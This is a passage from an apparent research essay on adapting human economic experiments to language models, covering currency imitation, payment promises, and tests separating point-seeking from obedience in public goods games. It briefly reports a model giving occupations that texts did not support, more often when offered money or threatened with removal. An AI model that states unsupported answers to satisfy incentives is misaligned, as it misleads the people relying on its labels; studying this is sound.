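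When the sure amount was also 10, the model lost nothing by choosing it. In 37.5 percent of sessions, the model took the sure amount in the currency that people preferred but not in the other. When the sure amount was only 5, this happened in 17.0 percent of sessions.

A liking for the currency can't easily explain the second figure. Suppose a Tenit is worth v Tanas to the model. The lottery is then worth 5v + 5 Tanas on average. Ten sure Tenits are worth 10v, which is more if v is above 1, and eight are worth more only if v is above 1.67. Five are worth 5v, which is always 5 less than the lottery. Caution could explain choosing five sure Tenits only if v is above 2, because otherwise even the lottery's worse result is at least as good. The reported human choices implied that people valued Tenits at least 9 percent more than Tanas, but were not evidence that they valued them twice as much.

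The sessions that make up the 17 percent therefore seem to reflect a habit of picking the popular currency more than a willingness to pay for it. But Yechiam and Tarabeih asked the models for their own preferences and did not tell them to maximise anything. Adding such an instruction would show whether the models still pick the popular currency when doing so conflicts with a stated goal.

The models did not always imitate less when imitation cost them money. In another experiment, they read about fictitious people who disliked losses, or who were happy to risk them, and then decided whether to accept coin flips. The description affected GPT-4o's choices most when the flip would win $6 or lose $5, even though refusing that flip gives up 50 cents on average. It had less effect when the flip would win or lose $6, so that refusing cost nothing on average. The size of the fictitious study, 43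 participants or 10,583, made no significant difference.

### Promises of payment

Researchers who adapt human experiments for language models have made opposite assumptions about monetary incentives. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) describes a game in which the experimenters changed "points" to "cents" to give the models an incentive to perform well. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), the experimenters kept the points from a human study but did not convert them into money, reasoning that models need no incentive to play.

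Meincke and colleagues found that promising models a tip did not raise their test scores, which favors the second view. But a model may already be doing its best on a test, and then no incentive could improve its score. A promise may have more effect when a model chooses between two things it can easily do.

*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-5.6 Luna labeled people's occupations from short texts and could decline to answer when a text gave too little evidence. For well-known people, it sometimes gave an occupation that the text did not support. After subtracting the rate for invented people, it did this 17.0 percent of the time, and 29.3 percent of the time when the prompt offered money for answering instead of declining.

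The offer clearly changed what the model did, but that doesn't mean the model wanted money, because an offer to pay for answers also shows that the researcher would like more of them. A threat to remove annotators with low accuracy raised the rate too, to 25.7 percent. An experimenter could test whether the money itself mattered by comparing the offer's effect with that of a plain statement that answers are preferable to blanks.

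*Artificial Effort* (2026) describes an experiment that gives models puzzles with or without a promise of money, and tells half of the models in each group to act as a human. If the promise improved performance only among models told to act as a human, they would probably be imitating how people respond to pay.

### Wanting points, obeying and recognising the game

If a model keeps all its points in a public goods game, it may be disposed to pursue points whether or not anyone has told it to. It may instead be following an instruction to maximise them, or it may have recognised the game and given the textbook answer, which is to contribute nothing. All three lead to the same choice in the standard game, but an experimenter can change the game so that they lead to different choices.

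| Change to the game | Wants points | Follows the stated goal | Gives the textbook answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt states no goal | Keeps | No prediction | Keeps |
| The prompt asks for as few points as possible | Keeps, at least sometimes | Contributes | Keeps |
| Contributing earns more, and the goal is to maximise | Contributes | Contributes | Keeps |

There is already some evidence from the first change. Li and Shirado stated no goal, and o1 still kept its points 80 percent of the time, which obedience to an explicit instruction can't explain. But they told the model that it was playing a game and how many points each option would earn. Most people would take this to mean that they should try to score well, and the model may have too.

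Asking the model to earn as few points as possible would remove that ambiguity. If it gave its points away, it would be following the goal, and an experimenter could assign it preferences over points by stating them. If it kept earning points despite the request, it would either have a preference for points or be repeating memorized answers.

The third change separates a model that has memorised the usual answer from one that works out the payoffs. In Huynh and colleagues' game, raising the multiplier from 2.9 to 3.1 would return 10.33 points to a player for every 10 contributed, so a selfish player would do best to contribute. Because the prompt would look almost the same, a model relying on memory would still keep its points, while one that worked out the payoffs would contribute.

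Disguising the game is a weaker test, because a model can still recognise it from its rules. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* left the game unnamed and called its two options blue and yellow. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, one model given a plain description of a shared pot remarked, before choosing, that this was a classic scenario often called a public goods game. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, whose main prompt did name the game, rewrote the prompt as a story for Llama 3.3 and o1-mini. Llama mostly kept cooperating and o1-mini mostly kept defecting, so the name alone did not cause the difference between them.

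If a model recognises the game, its choices are also harder to predict than the table suggests, because its training data include the theory that selfish players defect, the many experiments in which people cooperate, and the advice to copy the other player's last move. Li and Shirado did not tell their models how many rounds they would play, partly because the models might have learned from their training data that cooperation works best in repeated games. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models have distinct styles of play in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. This suggests that the models have not all memorised the same answer, but different models may have memorised different ones.

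An experimenter can also remove the conflict between earning points and helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), sharing information raises another player's payoff and leaves the sharer's own unchanged. A model that maximizes its own points has no reason to refuse, and a model that follows instructions should share if the task calls for it. Refusal would have to come from something else, such as a mistake or a learned habit of competing.

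The same approach would work for a model's preferences among topics, which are the nearest counterpart to curiosity in people. An experimenter could let a model choose what to write about, then offer increasing numbers of points for the topic it usually avoids. If the model switched at 10 points, its preference would seem to be worth 10 points. The experimenter could then repeat the offer but tell the model that a low score was better. A model that had wanted the points for themselves should still favor the topic that earned them, while one that had been following an implied goal of scoring high should return to its usual choice.
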